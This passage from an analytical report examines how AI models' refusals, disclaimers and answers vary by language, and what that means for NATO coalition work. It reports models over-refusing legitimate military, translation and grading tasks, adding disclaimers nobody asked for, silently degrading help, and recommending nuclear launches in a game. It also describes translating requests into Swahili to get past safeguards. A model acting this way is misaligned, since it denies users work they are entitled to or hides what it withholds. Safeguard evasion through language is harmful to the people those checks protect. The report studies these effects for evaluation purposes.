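| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.2% | 45.1% | 12.8% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
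| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 16.6% | 83.3% | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |
| MiniMax M2 | 8.7% | 69.7% | 21.3% | 0% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 97.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0% |

DeepSeek R1 had the highest answer rate of the 31 models and GPT-5 Nano the lowest. With 221 questions, chance could move a rate near 40% by 6 or 7 points either way, so the order of the Claude and Gemini models means little. The gap between them and GPT-5.2 is far too large to be due to chance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek have all released newer models since, so the table, which dates from early 2026, is not a guide to what a buyer would get now.

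The same Grok model refused twice as often when it was set to reason before answering. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned a blank response to about one question in eight, which a soldier might reasonably take for a technical fault.

GPT-5.2 almost never deflected, which is a little surprising because OpenAI had changed its training to reward partial and general answers over bare refusals, and that should produce deflections. One possible explanation is that this grading counts a reply as a refusal if it declines, even if it then points to something safe.

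Public models related to the three on GenAI.mil answered from 1.5% to 58.1% of the time in this test. The government versions may have different system prompts and safeguards, so their rates could be quite different.

NATO's military headquarters runs Mistral Small, which was not among the 31. EdgeRunner's own model built on Mistral Small 3.2 refused 33.8% of the questions even after further training on military material. Another EdgeRunner model, built on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, refused 96.7%, compared with 97.0% for the original, so training a model on military subjects evidently does not stop it from refusing to discuss them.

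These figures don't measure how often a model would refuse ordinary military requests, because the veterans picked questions they expected models to refuse. Few such questions would come up in a supply clerk's working day. The rates also depend heavily on the exact questions. FitzGerald and colleagues had three models write 1,500 variations on the veterans' questions, and answer rates rose, from 66.7% to 86.7% for DeepSeek R1 and from 4.2% to 15.9% for GPT-5.2. The models ranked in much the same order on both sets, with a correlation above 0.9, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages.

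EdgeRunner also sells military models, and the paper concludes that armed forces need models built for them from scratch. The measurements could still be accurate, but the company chose the questions and keeps the veterans' set private, so outsiders cannot check whether a public chatbot ought to answer all of them. The published method mentions no system prompt telling the models who was asking. If a model could not distinguish soldiers from other users, it may have had better grounds for refusing than the word "legitimate" suggests.

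The test also does not check whether answers were correct. It counts a confident wrong answer as an answer, along with any vague reply that contains none of the marker words.

The paper doesn't state what language the questions were in. They were almost certainly all in English, since every refusal marker on the published list is English. The test would probably have counted a Spanish reply opening with "no puedo" ("I can't") as an answer. It therefore provides results for only one language and can't show how refusals vary between languages.

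### Refusing to translate or summarise

Interpreters and analysts often ask a model to rework a text that somebody else wrote. The closest test of this comes from the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, where clerks use small models on the court's own computers to draft translations and summaries, and where criminal rulings describe violence in detail. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) took 100 of the most disturbing passages from public rulings and prepared each in German, French, Italian and English. They then asked five open-weight models to translate or summarise the passages, separately varying the language of the passage, the output and the instruction. Each model received all 5,200 resulting prompts three times.

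The team counted refusals and also disclaimers, meaning warnings about the content that nobody had asked for.

| Model | Refused to translate | Refused to summarise | Disclaimer on translation | Disclaimer on summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.4% | 7.2% | 9.4% | 3.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 7.0% | 14.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Apertus 70B | 0.2% | 0% | 8.1% | 10.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.2% | 0% | 26.5% | 8.2% |
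| Qwen3 32B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A test that counted only refusals would have rated Gemma 4 and Qwen3 as equally good. A clerk using them would notice the difference, because Gemma attached a comment to about one translation in four. Such a comment could do more damage in a military setting. If an interpreter passed on a translated threat with the model's warning attached, the listener might mistake the warning for part of the message.

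The output language had a strong effect that differed by model. Llama refused 13.6% of translations into French, 5.4% into English and 1.9% into German. GPT-OSS refused most often when translating into Italian (9.0%) and least often into English (4.4%). Gemma added disclaimers to 41.2% of its translations into English and 20% to 24% of those into the other languages. NATO's military headquarters also runs a Llama model, so it would be worth checking whether the Llama result holds there.

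The instruction language had a more consistent effect. With the passage and output language held fixed, both models that refused did so more often when the instruction was in the language of the passage than when it was in the output language. The odds of refusal rose by a factor of 1.6 for Llama and 2.6 for GPT-OSS. A refusal rate of 5% would therefore become about 8% for Llama and 12% for GPT-OSS.

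On this evidence, an analyst who wants an English summary of a French report should write the instruction in English. But an interpreter translating an English report into French should write the instruction in French, despite the common advice to fall back on English. The factors are averages over several language pairs, so results for a particular pair may differ.

Both the language of the request and the language of the output can change a model's behaviour when the content stays the same. This partly answers a question about the American adviser who asks in English for a leaflet in Ukrainian. However, the test did not include Ukrainian, and it involved translating an existing passage rather than writing a leaflet.

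Refusals also depended heavily on chance. About 81% of the combinations of prompt and model produced no refusal or disclaimer in any of the three runs, 6% produced one every time, and the remaining 13% produced one in some runs but not others. An interpreter who met a refusal could often have got the translation by sending the same request again, and one who reported the fault might find that nobody could reproduce it.

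Softening is harder to measure than refusal. The researchers asked three model judges whether each output had toned down or dropped explicit details, but the judges' agreement on translations was barely better than chance. Agreement was somewhat better on summaries, and one judge flagged 12.3% of those Llama wrote. The researchers read some of the flagged summaries and found that the model sometimes left out crucial details of the offence. The court's staff know the languages they work in and can compare a summary with its source, but an analyst who relies on the model because they can't read the source has no way to make that comparison.

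These rates would not apply to everyday military translation. The passages were the most severe of 648 candidates, and most described sexual offences. They are closer to the material war crimes investigators handle than to a logistics report. Most versions of the passages were also machine translations, which the team made with Grok 4.3 because most mainstream models refused to translate some of the passages.

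Older work shows that translation blocks can look arbitrary. *MultiSlav* (2025) tested GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM-2 on a standard set of sentences. GPT-3.5 returned nothing in 0.55% of cases and PaLM-2 in 0.12%, always on subjects such as drugs, killing or explosives. The sentence "When the official arrived, the apartment exploded" was translated into Polish but triggered the content filter when the target language was Czech. A press officer preparing a bulletin with that sentence for both allies would have received only the Polish version. Both models are long obsolete, and such blocks were rare even then.

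Abusive language also causes refusals. Intelligence staff who monitor extremist channels may want posts translated into English before they sort them. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) examined a similar process, using toxic social media posts in 17 languages. The small Llama 3.1 8B declined to translate some of the posts, and these were the ones the exercise was meant to find, so an analyst relying on it would miss the worst messages.

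Automatic counts of these refusals were unreliable in some languages. People who checked the answers that software had flagged as refusals confirmed all of those in German, 70% in Ukrainian and only 40% in Levantine Arabic. Without this check, Arabic would have seemed to cause more refusals than it did. A copy of the model with extra training in translation never refused in the sample that people checked, which fits the expectation that dedicated translation models seldom refuse.

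### Refusals triggered by quoted text

A model can also refuse when asked only to judge or label a text. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) asked Llama-2-13B to grade translations of Chinese social media posts. The model refused 4.97% of the time because the posts contained swear words, most of which expressed anger at an event rather than attacking a person. *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs* (2024) reports that Claude 3.5 declined to translate offensive passages and song lyrics, which it treated as copyrighted.

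Newer models still have this problem. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 as a judge to classify other models' refusals. In five cases the provider's content filter stopped it from returning a label because the examples quoted requests about weapons, violence or misuse of code, even though the judge had not been asked to carry out those requests. A Claude model had also declined to grade some of the answers in Dahir's Somali test.

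The same fault affected grading when FitzGerald and colleagues used a model judge without the word search. The judge marked many full answers to military questions as refusals. They attributed this to the judge's own safety training, which made it react to the violent content instead of following the grading task. An intelligence unit that used a model to sort captured documents could get wrong labels in the same way, and these would be harder to spot than refusals.

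Most of this evidence concerns English or Chinese text. It shows that quoted material can trigger a refusal, but not whether a Russian mine-laying manual is more likely to do so than an English one. The Swiss test comes closest to making that comparison. GPT-OSS refused to translate 10.7% of passages when the source was in English and 4.7% when it was in French, though this may not hold for other models or languages.

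### Answers that change with the language

Even if a model never refuses, it can give two allies different answers when they use different languages. Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025), in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, asked GPT-3.5 how many people had died in each of 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinian targets and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurdish targets. They gave the date and place of each strike and asked each question 50 times in each of the two languages of the relevant conflict.

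The estimates were about 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish, each give or take 11 or 12 points. If an analyst asking in Arabic read that 30 people had died, a colleague asking in Hebrew would typically have read about 20. The model was also more likely to deny that the strike had happened, or to describe a different event, when asked in the attacker's language. Some Turkish answers about strikes on Kurdish targets instead reported that the PKK, a Kurdish militant group, had killed 13 Turks in a cave. Counting such answers as zero deaths would widen the gap to more than 50%.

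The higher figures, which the model gave in Arabic, were wrong as well as the lower ones. They were well above both the Arabic press reports of the same strikes and a standard academic database of conflict deaths. The researchers think the model could not match a particular strike to its death toll and instead gave the numbers for better-known and deadlier attacks, which the victims' side had covered more. In the Turkish press, they found a death toll for only one of the 50 Turkish strikes. Averaging the answers from two languages would therefore not have produced a reliable figure.

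The descriptions differed as well as the numbers. Arabic answers mentioned civilian deaths more than twice as often as Hebrew ones, and Hebrew answers used the word "terrorist" more than six times as often. An officer drafting a report from either set would have started with a slant they had not chosen.

GPT-3.5 is obsolete, and the researchers repeated only a small part of the test on GPT-4, where they found the same tendency. Current models can also search the web, but the study doesn't show whether this would correct the numbers or introduce the slant of the sources found in that language.

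A test of much newer models suggests that language still shifts their political judgements. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rate their agreement with 20 statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages. Half of the statements were pro-Russian and half were pro-Ukrainian. Each language's score was the average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus the average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones. A model that gave the pro-Russian statements 15 out of 100 and the pro-Ukrainian ones 85 would score −70.

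Scores were negative, meaning pro-Ukrainian, in every language, but to different degrees. Ukrainian scored −70, Swedish −54, Russian −45 and Mandarin −43. In countries whose languages scored closer to zero, the public tended to view Russia more favourably (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries) and the government tended to give Ukraine less aid (a correlation of −0.71 across 41 donors).

Chupilkin suggests that competing wartime narratives have entered the training text in each language, but does not trace any of them. Part of the pattern may instead come from models' weakness in some languages. A model that handles a language poorly may give middling ratings to every statement, and that alone would pull the score towards zero and make the language look friendlier to Russia. The score closest to zero was in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic with very little text online.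 Weakness in the language could not explain the results in Russian or Mandarin, which models handle well.

All 67,200 ratings in the final data were valid, so a count of missing answers would have shown no difference between the languages. A Ukrainian liaison officer and a partner working in Russian could each ask how far NATO's expansion was to blame for the war, get a fluent reply, and never learn that the two replies leaned differently. However, these results are ratings on a scale, and a 25-point gap in agreement may look smaller in written analysis.

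Refusals and moral commentary about the past can also vary by language. According to *High-Risk Memories?* (2026), Google's old chatbot Bard added moral judgements to over 80% of its English answers about particular wartime atrocities against Poles in Ukraine, and about a quarter as often in Russian. An analyst might read meaning into that difference in tone, even though it had nothing to do with the events.

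### A nuclear decision in four languages

Only one of the multilingual tests covered here asked models to recommend military action. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had each model advise a fictional country in the last round of a board game. The country has nuclear weapons and its opponent has none. The model picks a level of pressure from 0 to 10, where 10 is a nuclear launch that wins the game at no risk. The prompt mentions neither civilians nor ethics. Touchent ran nine models 30 times in each of four languages and three situations. The table gives launch rates for five of the models when their side was already winning and did not need to launch.

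| Model | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 53% | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 97% | 100% | 93% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |

Switching from English to French stopped Claude Sonnet from launching and made Gemini launch every time. English and French are NATO's official languages, so two planning cells using the same model in different languages could get opposite advice. Which cell got the aggressive advice could depend on the model. GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large launched almost every time in all four languages.

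Claude's restraint in Japanese also depended on the scenario. When the country was losing and only a launch could save it, Sonnet launched in 90% of the Japanese runs, compared with 97% of the English runs. Portuguese sometimes made a launch more likely. When the two sides were level, Opus launched in 30% of the Portuguese runs and none of the English ones.

Touchent then varied the language of the prompt and the language in which Sonnet had to write its reasoning separately. With an English prompt, the launch rate was 93% when Sonnet reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt and English reasoning, the rate was 80%, not clearly different from 93%. If an officer writes in one language but the software tells the model to reason in another, the model might therefore answer as it would if the officer had written in the reasoning language.

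In the same situation, the launch rate in English was only 40% before Touchent added the instruction to reason in English. That instruction alone raised it to 93%, a larger change than many of those from switching languages. Claude Opus 4.6 translated the prompts, so some of the differences between languages may also come from its wording.

These results show decisions, not refusals. Touchent chose the game because some models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly about using nuclear weapons. The game format avoided those refusals, and nobody counted how often each model would have refused the direct question in each language. The test also provides little evidence about real staff work, where a model would have more information and a commander would have the final say.

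### The missing test

No known study measures refusals of military requests across several languages, though one may exist, perhaps on a classified network. Combining a military refusal rate from one source with a language gap from another is not a sound substitute. Results for Claude Opus 4.5, which appears in both kinds of test, show why.

| Claude Opus 4.5, refusal rate | Anthropic's harmless requests | EdgeRunner's military questions |
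|---|---|---|
| English | 0.22% | 45.1% |
| Hindi | 1.49% | Not measured |

Adding the language gap of 1.27 points to the military rate of 45.1% gives 46.4% for the empty cell. Multiplying is equally natural, since the model refused harmless requests 6.8 times as often in Hindi as in English, but it gives an impossible 307%. Statisticians often avoid this problem by multiplying odds instead of rates, which gives about 85%. All three methods start from the same three numbers, which aren't enough to determine which method is right.

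The true figure could be below 45%. The language gap for harmless requests comes from questions that the model nearly always answers. A military question about explosives looks much more like a harmful request, and in many low-resource languages models refuse harmful requests less often than in English. In the invented example of the refusal direction, a harmful request scored 7.0 in English and 4.2 in language C, and the model refused requests that scored above 5. The model would refuse a soldier's question that scored 6 in English. In language C, the same proportional drop would reduce the score to 3.6, and the model would answer. This effect may not apply to Hindi, which has far more text than the languages where it is strongest, but it could well apply to Somali.

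A question's topic and its language may also affect different parts of a system. A safeguard classifier might block a question in any language because it mentions nerve agents, while the main model's caution varies from one language to another. If the classifier had already blocked the question, the main model's language gap would make no difference. If the classifier worked poorly in that language, the main model would receive a question that the classifier had usually blocked in the English test.

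A model's starting refusal rate also limits how much a change of language can raise or lower it. GPT-5.2 refused 95.2% of the veterans' questions, so its rate could rise by at most 4.8 points in another language but could fall much further. DeepSeek R1 refused 25.8%, so its rate has more room to rise than to fall. The same language could therefore make one model look stricter and another more lenient.

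To fill the empty cell, researchers would have to put the same military questions to the same system in both languages. Outsiders would struggle to do this with EdgeRunner's material, because the company has released only one of its three sets of questions, a set of 1,047 that GPT-OSS-120B wrote. FitzGerald and colleagues concede that many of these are unrealistic and some are unanswerable. For example, one is about "the carrier's" electronic defences but doesn't specify which carrier. GPT-OSS-120B was also prompted to write requests that a well-behaved assistant should refuse, so a high refusal rate on a Latvian translation of the set would not show that a medic in Latvia had been denied useful help.

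## What differences between languages would mean for a coalition

Without such a test, any account of how language gaps would affect a coalition is an inference. The inference has five steps, and each step has weaker evidence than the one before.

1. Models refuse the same civilian requests at different rates in different languages. Governments, developers and academic groups have all measured this.
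2. Models refuse many military questions in English. FitzGerald and colleagues measured this with questions that veterans expected models to refuse.
3. Refusals of military questions would also vary by language. This is an inference, with some support from the Swiss court test, where refusals to translate violent passages changed with the language although the content stayed the same.
4. The models that allied forces use would show such differences. This is less certain, because those models may have their own system prompts, classifiers or extra training.
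5. The differences would be large enough to affect the work. This depends on who uses the model, in which languages, and what they do after a refusal.

### One headquarters, two languages

In a hypothetical coalition headquarters, 50 officers work in English and 50 in Arabic, all with the same model. Each officer asks 20 acceptable questions a week on sensitive subjects such as explosives or chemical hazards, so each group asks 1,000. If the model refused at the rates Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.37% in English and 1.09% in Arabic, the English speakers would get about 4 refusals a week and the Arabic speakers about 11. In any one week, an English-speaking officer would have a 7% chance of at least one refusal and an Arabic-speaking officer a 20% chance.

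These chances hold only if refusals fall evenly across users. Refusals would probably cluster by subject, so an ammunition officer might get several while a colleague in personnel got none. The rates also come from civilian prompts and a model that Anthropic has since replaced. Rates for military questions could be much higher in both languages, and the gap between the languages could be wider or narrower.

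Seven extra refusals a week among 50 people would be a nuisance, but the officers' reactions could matter more. Some would rephrase the question or ask it in English. Others would give up and get less help than their English-speaking colleagues. An officer in a hurry might type the question into a chatbot on a personal phone, which could leak sensitive information.

An Arabic-speaking officer might also suspect that the host nation had restricted the system on purpose. *Technology and Trust* (Posey and Stenzel, 2024) treats trust between people as essential to interoperability, the ability of allied forces to work together. A technical fault that looked deliberate could damage that trust, though this is speculation.

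### A partner unit with weaker limits

Suppose the coalition also gives a small open-weight model to a partner unit that works in Swahili. A soldier planning a crime or an outsider with a stolen login might send it harmful requests. At the rates Aziz and colleagues measured, Qwen2.5-7B would fail to refuse about 14 of every 100 harmful requests in high-resource languages and about 77 of every 100 in Swahili. For Gemma-2-9B, the figures would be about 6 and 14.

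Some of the requests that got past the model would produce gibberish, as most did in the Somali test. The Arabic and Swahili figures also come from different models. If the partner unit had one of the best closed models instead, the gap might be small, as it was for GPT-5.6 Luna.

Anyone with access to the model, not only the partner unit, could exploit the weakness by translating a request into Swahili and translating the answer back. This would be possible even if no Swahili-speaking unit had joined the coalition, because the model accepts Swahili from any user.

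A headquarters might also set its own limits, such as a system prompt that tells the model never to recommend targets. Tests with requests about crime and weapons don't show whether a model would follow that instruction as reliably in Swahili as in English.

### Documents that go missing

A refusal that a user would see in a chat may go unnoticed in an automated pipeline. Suppose a program sends 8,000 English reports and 2,000 Arabic ones to a model, asks for an English summary of each, and loads the summaries into a database. If the model refuses 1% of the English reports and 5% of the Arabic ones, 80 English and 100 Arabic reports will be missing from the database. The program will still show a success rate of 98.2%, so nobody will have a reason to look further.

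The missing reports would probably be concentrated in certain subjects. If 200 of the Arabic reports dealt with bomb-making and all 100 Arabic refusals were among them, half of the Arabic reports on that subject would be missing. An analyst who searched the database might conclude that the threat was declining in the area those reports covered.

The losses could also fall mainly on English reports. In the Swiss test, GPT-OSS refused to translate passages from English more often than from French. In either case, the total across languages would not show the difference.

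Two incidents with Claude Fable 5 show how software can withhold help without making it obvious, though neither involved language. In one, the benchmark, only a separate log showed that a weaker model had taken over. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, testers disagreed about how to count the weaker model's answers. Artificial Analysis blended them into its scores, while Vals AI also published scores that counted every refusal as a failure. A headquarters that used the blended scores would not see how often its chosen model had refused.

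The other incident came at the model's launch in June 2026. Understanding AI reported that Fable 5 silently gave worse answers to people who asked for help training advanced language models. After strong criticism, Anthropic replaced this with a visible switch to an older model.

### Why English tests are a poor guide

A commander who has tested a model in English can't safely assume it will behave roughly the same way in Arabic. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each refused 0.04% of harmless requests in English. In Arabic, Sonnet refused 0.07% and Haiku refused 0.43%, about six times Sonnet's rate. Both Arabic rates are tiny, but the difference between them is probably too large to be chance.

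The ranking of two models can even reverse from one language to another. Opus 4.5 refused fewer harmless requests than Opus 4.6 in English (0.22% against 0.37%) but more in Arabic (1.35% against 1.09%). These differences are close to the margin of error, so the reversal may be due to chance.

The commander could still reasonably guess that a small model will probably refuse fewer harmful requests in Amharic than in French, because small models generally refuse fewer in languages with little training text. But the size of the drop depends heavily on the model, as the Swahili figures for Qwen and Gemma show. Ivanova points out that a language's resource status has several dimensions, so the label "low-resource" is only a rough guide.

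An experiment by Aziz and colleagues shows how hard it is to predict what will carry over between languages. They trained a small classifier on the models' activations in ten high-resource languages. The classifier strengthened the harmfulness signal in requests it classified as harmful and removed the signal from the rest. They measured the effect in six low-resource languages by subtracting the refusal rate for harmless requests from the rate for harmful ones, so a higher result means the model distinguishes better between the two.

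| Model | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 points | 75.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 points | 38.6 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 points | 19.0 points |

The same method helped two models and made the third worse. A commander who sees only a model's English answers has much less information than these researchers had.

Safeguard classifiers could add to the uncertainty. Anthropic screens requests to Fable 5.1 for cyber misuse with a probe that reads the model's activations and passes suspicious traffic to a second model, which helps decide whether to block it. In the small models that Aziz and colleagues studied, harmful requests in low-resource languages got lower harmfulness scores. If the same happened in Fable 5.1, a probe tuned mainly on English could miss harmful requests in those languages. This is an inference from far smaller and older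 models.

Even results in English can go out of date when the developer updates the model. Anthropic asked two versions of Opus which demographic groups would have the most severe and rapid symptoms after low-concentration nerve agent exposure in public. Opus 4.5 treated this as an emergency medicine question and answered, but Opus 4.6 refused because the references to particular groups, public places and a specific agent suggested someone was planning an attack. Anthropic acknowledges that the underlying information is standard in emergency response training. A military medical planner could lose access to such an answer after an upgrade.

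### NATO's principles of responsible use

In its 2021 AI strategy, NATO committed itself and its members to six principles for military AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. None of them mentions language. They apply to all types of AI and are a baseline, since some allies also have national principles.

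NATO's reliability principle requires AI applications to have "explicit, well-defined use cases" and requires testing within those use cases throughout the application's life. Tests in English might seem sufficient if a headquarters defines the use case as "summarising intelligence reports", but they clearly would not be if it defines the use case as "summarising Arabic intelligence reports in English". The principle doesn't require the narrower definition, but the differences between languages are a good reason to use it.

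General-purpose models are hard to fit to this principle, because staff can use one assistant for hundreds of tasks. NATO's revised strategy of 2024 calls frontier models "multi-purpose" and says that allied test facilities can examine AI under a variety of technological, procedural and operational conditions. Language could reasonably count as one of these conditions, though the strategy doesn't name it.

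Governability requires that people can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The missing Arabic summaries would be an unintended consequence, and staff would have no way to detect it if the pipeline reported only its overall success rate. A commander who did not know about the problem would have no reason to switch the system off.

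It is also unclear whose intentions the governability principle refers to. The developer may have intended the model to refuse to discuss nerve agents, while the headquarters bought it to help its medics.

It is less clear that the bias principle applies. It covers unintended bias in general, but the strategy's examples are gender, ethnicity and personal attributes. Worse service for Arabic-speaking officers could fall under it, although the cause would be the language they typed in rather than who they were.

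### Two reports that contradict each other

NATO officials already worry about AI systems that give a commander conflicting information. At a conference in Denver in May 2026, Major General Paul Lynch, who directs NATO's intelligence policy, described a hypothetical case in which two allies send a NATO commander contradictory intelligence reports. Each ally has a national AI model, trained on that country's satellite imagery and way of labelling it. Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* quotes Lynch asking which report the commander should use, and with what confidence.

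Lynch wants common standards for how allies train and document models, how they label AI-assisted reports, and how much confidence each use requires. Commanders could then ask whose model produced a report and what data it was trained on.

These questions would be less useful if the contradiction came from language. Suppose two planning cells use the same model, one in English and one in French, and get opposite advice, as could have happened with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Touchent's nuclear game. The documentation would list the same model and training data for both cells. Unless it also recorded the language of the prompt, the commander would be unable to explain the disagreement.

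A refusal could be harder to notice than the conflict Lynch described. Two contradictory reports at least show the commander that something is wrong, but if one cell's model refused to summarise a document, the commander might receive only one report and see no conflict.

### Objections and replies

**English and French.** NATO works in English and French and requires its international staff to have at least a working level in one of them (NATO, 2011). Models handle both languages well, and Opus 4.6's gap between the two was small enough to be due to chance. This objection is largely right for routine questions at NATO headquarters.

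It is weaker where the work involves other languages. Partner forces may use neither English nor French, and intelligence staff read documents in many languages. A NATO vacancy for a translation post lists as an asset the ability to help check translations from or into "the main non-NATO languages". An English-only rule for prompts would leave those documents in their original languages, and a document's language can also affect refusals.

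The most persuasive objection, at least for widely spoken languages and civilian subjects, is that the gaps in frontier models are small. Opus 4.6's gaps between English and the other six languages were all below one percentage point, and the largest gap for the older Claude models in the same tables was about 1.5 points. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 refused no harmless requests in any of seven languages. In an ordinary chat, a gap the size of Opus 4.6's would rarely matter.

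But some coalition members may not have frontier models. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that Washington decides which allies can use the models most capable of cyber operations. The International Centre for Defence and Security's *Europeanising NATO* (2026) describes European allies' adoption of military AI as uneven. An ally without access to the best closed models might use a small open-weight one, where the gaps between languages can be much larger. NATO's military headquarters also runs open-weight models.

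Nor would language be a coalition's biggest problem with AI, given the political and bureaucratic obstacles that CSET found.

Human interpreters also leave things out, soften threats and make mistakes. No study described here compares their error rates with those of models on the same military material, and models may well be better in some languages. Interpreters are scarce, so the alternative to an imperfect model may be no translation at all.

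An interpreter's habitual errors, however, affect only the conversations that person handles, while a fault in a shared model can simultaneously affect every headquarters that uses it. A commander can also ask an interpreter whether they left anything out, but a model may give a wrong answer to the same question.

Allies already work together under different national rules. A country may attach caveats to its participation that limit what its forces will do or what information it will share. Posey and Stenzel expect NATO's data systems to need "gates" for information that a member's caveats prevent it from sharing, even though this makes operations less effective. If the alliance can operate under those limits, it can presumably also operate with a model that refuses more requests in Arabic.

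Governments choose the caveats they place on their forces and can tell a commander about them in advance, so the commander can assign a task to another unit if one country's rules forbid it. But nobody chose the differences in refusal rates between languages, and in most cases nobody has measured them for the system in use, so a commander usually can't plan around them.

This contrast is weaker in practice, because national rules are not always clear either. In *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, Oktenli (2026) considers two allies that share an autonomous kill chain (the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it) but have different thresholds for permitting a lethal action. Oktenli proposes that each state declare its threshold in machine-readable form before the allies use the system. A headquarters could declare a model's language gaps in a similar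 way, but it would have to measure them first.

**Government versions.** Armed forces may buy versions of models that refuse less. This is plausible because Anthropic already offers one model in two versions with different safeguards, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and directs some cybersecurity users to versions with fewer restrictions. If a government version almost never refused legitimate questions in any language, the gap in over-refusal between languages would almost disappear.

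A model that refuses less often could still answer more harmful requests in some languages than in others. Without the app's system prompt, Fable 5.1 refused less but gave more harmful answers, and Anthropic's pooled figures don't show whether that increase was the same in every language. A government version with looser rules could likewise refuse few harmless requests in Arabic or Swahili but answer more harmful ones in one language than in the other. Public figures for the commercial models can't show whether this would happen, because the government versions may have different instructions and classifiers.

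## Testing for the differences and reducing them

An alliance could find out how a model's refusals vary by language only by testing the version it plans to use. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, has published some guidance on such tests in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (7 July 2026). CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The brief covers how much a model would help an attacker but doesn't discuss over-refusal, so an alliance would have to add legitimate requests to the tests itself.

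### Designing the test

The test needs some requests that the model should answer and some that it should refuse, matched as closely as possible in wording. Neuwinger and colleagues describe a practical way to write them. They cut the dangerous phrase out of a harmful request, translate the remaining template, and fill the gap in the target language with either a harmful or a harmless phrase. The translating model sees only the template, so it is less likely to refuse. Military specialists should still decide which requests deserve an answer, because human raters rejected about a third of the "harmless" labels in their dataset.

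Native speakers should then adapt the requests. The Frontier Model Forum warns that translated English tests read unnaturally, drift in meaning and miss harms that have no English equivalent. It wants people who know both the language and the subject, but they are rare. Local references also change which requests draw harmful answers. When Neuwinger and colleagues kept the rest of the wording fixed, local and generic phrases drew harmful answers about equally often. But of the requests that worked with at least one kind of phrase, only 40% to 45% worked with both.

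The forum warns that translators and online translation services can leak sensitive prompts, and that export control law may restrict who can read them. Both problems would be awkward for an alliance. Under export controls, for example, a Latvian chemical defence officer might need American permission to check the Latvian translation of a prompt written in the United States.

Tests should report results separately for harmless requests, plain harmful requests and jailbreaking prompts. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), two small models' refusal rates for jailbreaking prompts were 28 and 41 points higher in Bengali than in English, probably because the models followed long role-play instructions less well in Bengali, not because they were more cautious. Plain harmful requests generally drew more harmful answers outside English,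 so a pooled score would have obscured both effects.

The requests must also be hard enough to produce errors. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 earned perfect safety scores on *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), in English alone and across four languages including English, so the test could not have revealed a gap between languages in either model. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 across all four, which implies an average of about 0.49 in the other three.

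Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, show how to separate the effect of language from noise. They studied guards, which are safeguard classifiers that approve or block each step an AI agent takes. They translated the user's request, reworded it in English in six ways, and made a "placebo" version that differed only in its spacing. They ran the commercially hosted guards three times on every version. These controls are needed because a 2% change in a model's decisions after translation is no evidence of a language effect if adding a space changes just as many.

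Limits on answer length can create a false gap between languages. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* that a limit of 1,024 tokens (fragments of words) cut off 10% of one model's answers, and that this share varied by 6.8 percentage points between language combinations. A limit of 4,096 tokens cut off 0.8%.

The same experiment is a reason to test mixed-language requests, which staff in a multinational headquarters probably type often. When Zhou and colleagues translated part of an English request into Spanish, Mistral Small 4's refusal rate differed by 13.7 points depending on whether they translated the instruction or the harmful content. This result was exploratory, and GPT-5.4-mini showed almost no difference, but NATO's military headquarters runs a version of Mistral Small.

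Finally, testers should test the model alone and then the complete system, with its system prompt, classifiers and document search. The forum recommends testing both because weaker safety outside English could come from the model, the classifiers or both, and the remedy depends on the source. It also recommends breaking down results by language, dialect, type of harm and disagreement between graders.

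Graders need a category for answers that neither help nor refuse. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* examined harmless-looking answers from four small models that had to reply in Chinese or Hindi. Of these answers, 40.0% were real refusals, while in 51.5% the model cited trouble with the language or produced something unusable.

### How many prompts a test needs

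The number of prompts depends mostly on the size of the gap. Suppose the prompts are independent, the tester accepts a 5% risk of reporting a gap that doesn't exist (a two-sided test), and wants an 80% chance of detecting one that does. For true rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number needed in each language is roughly:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

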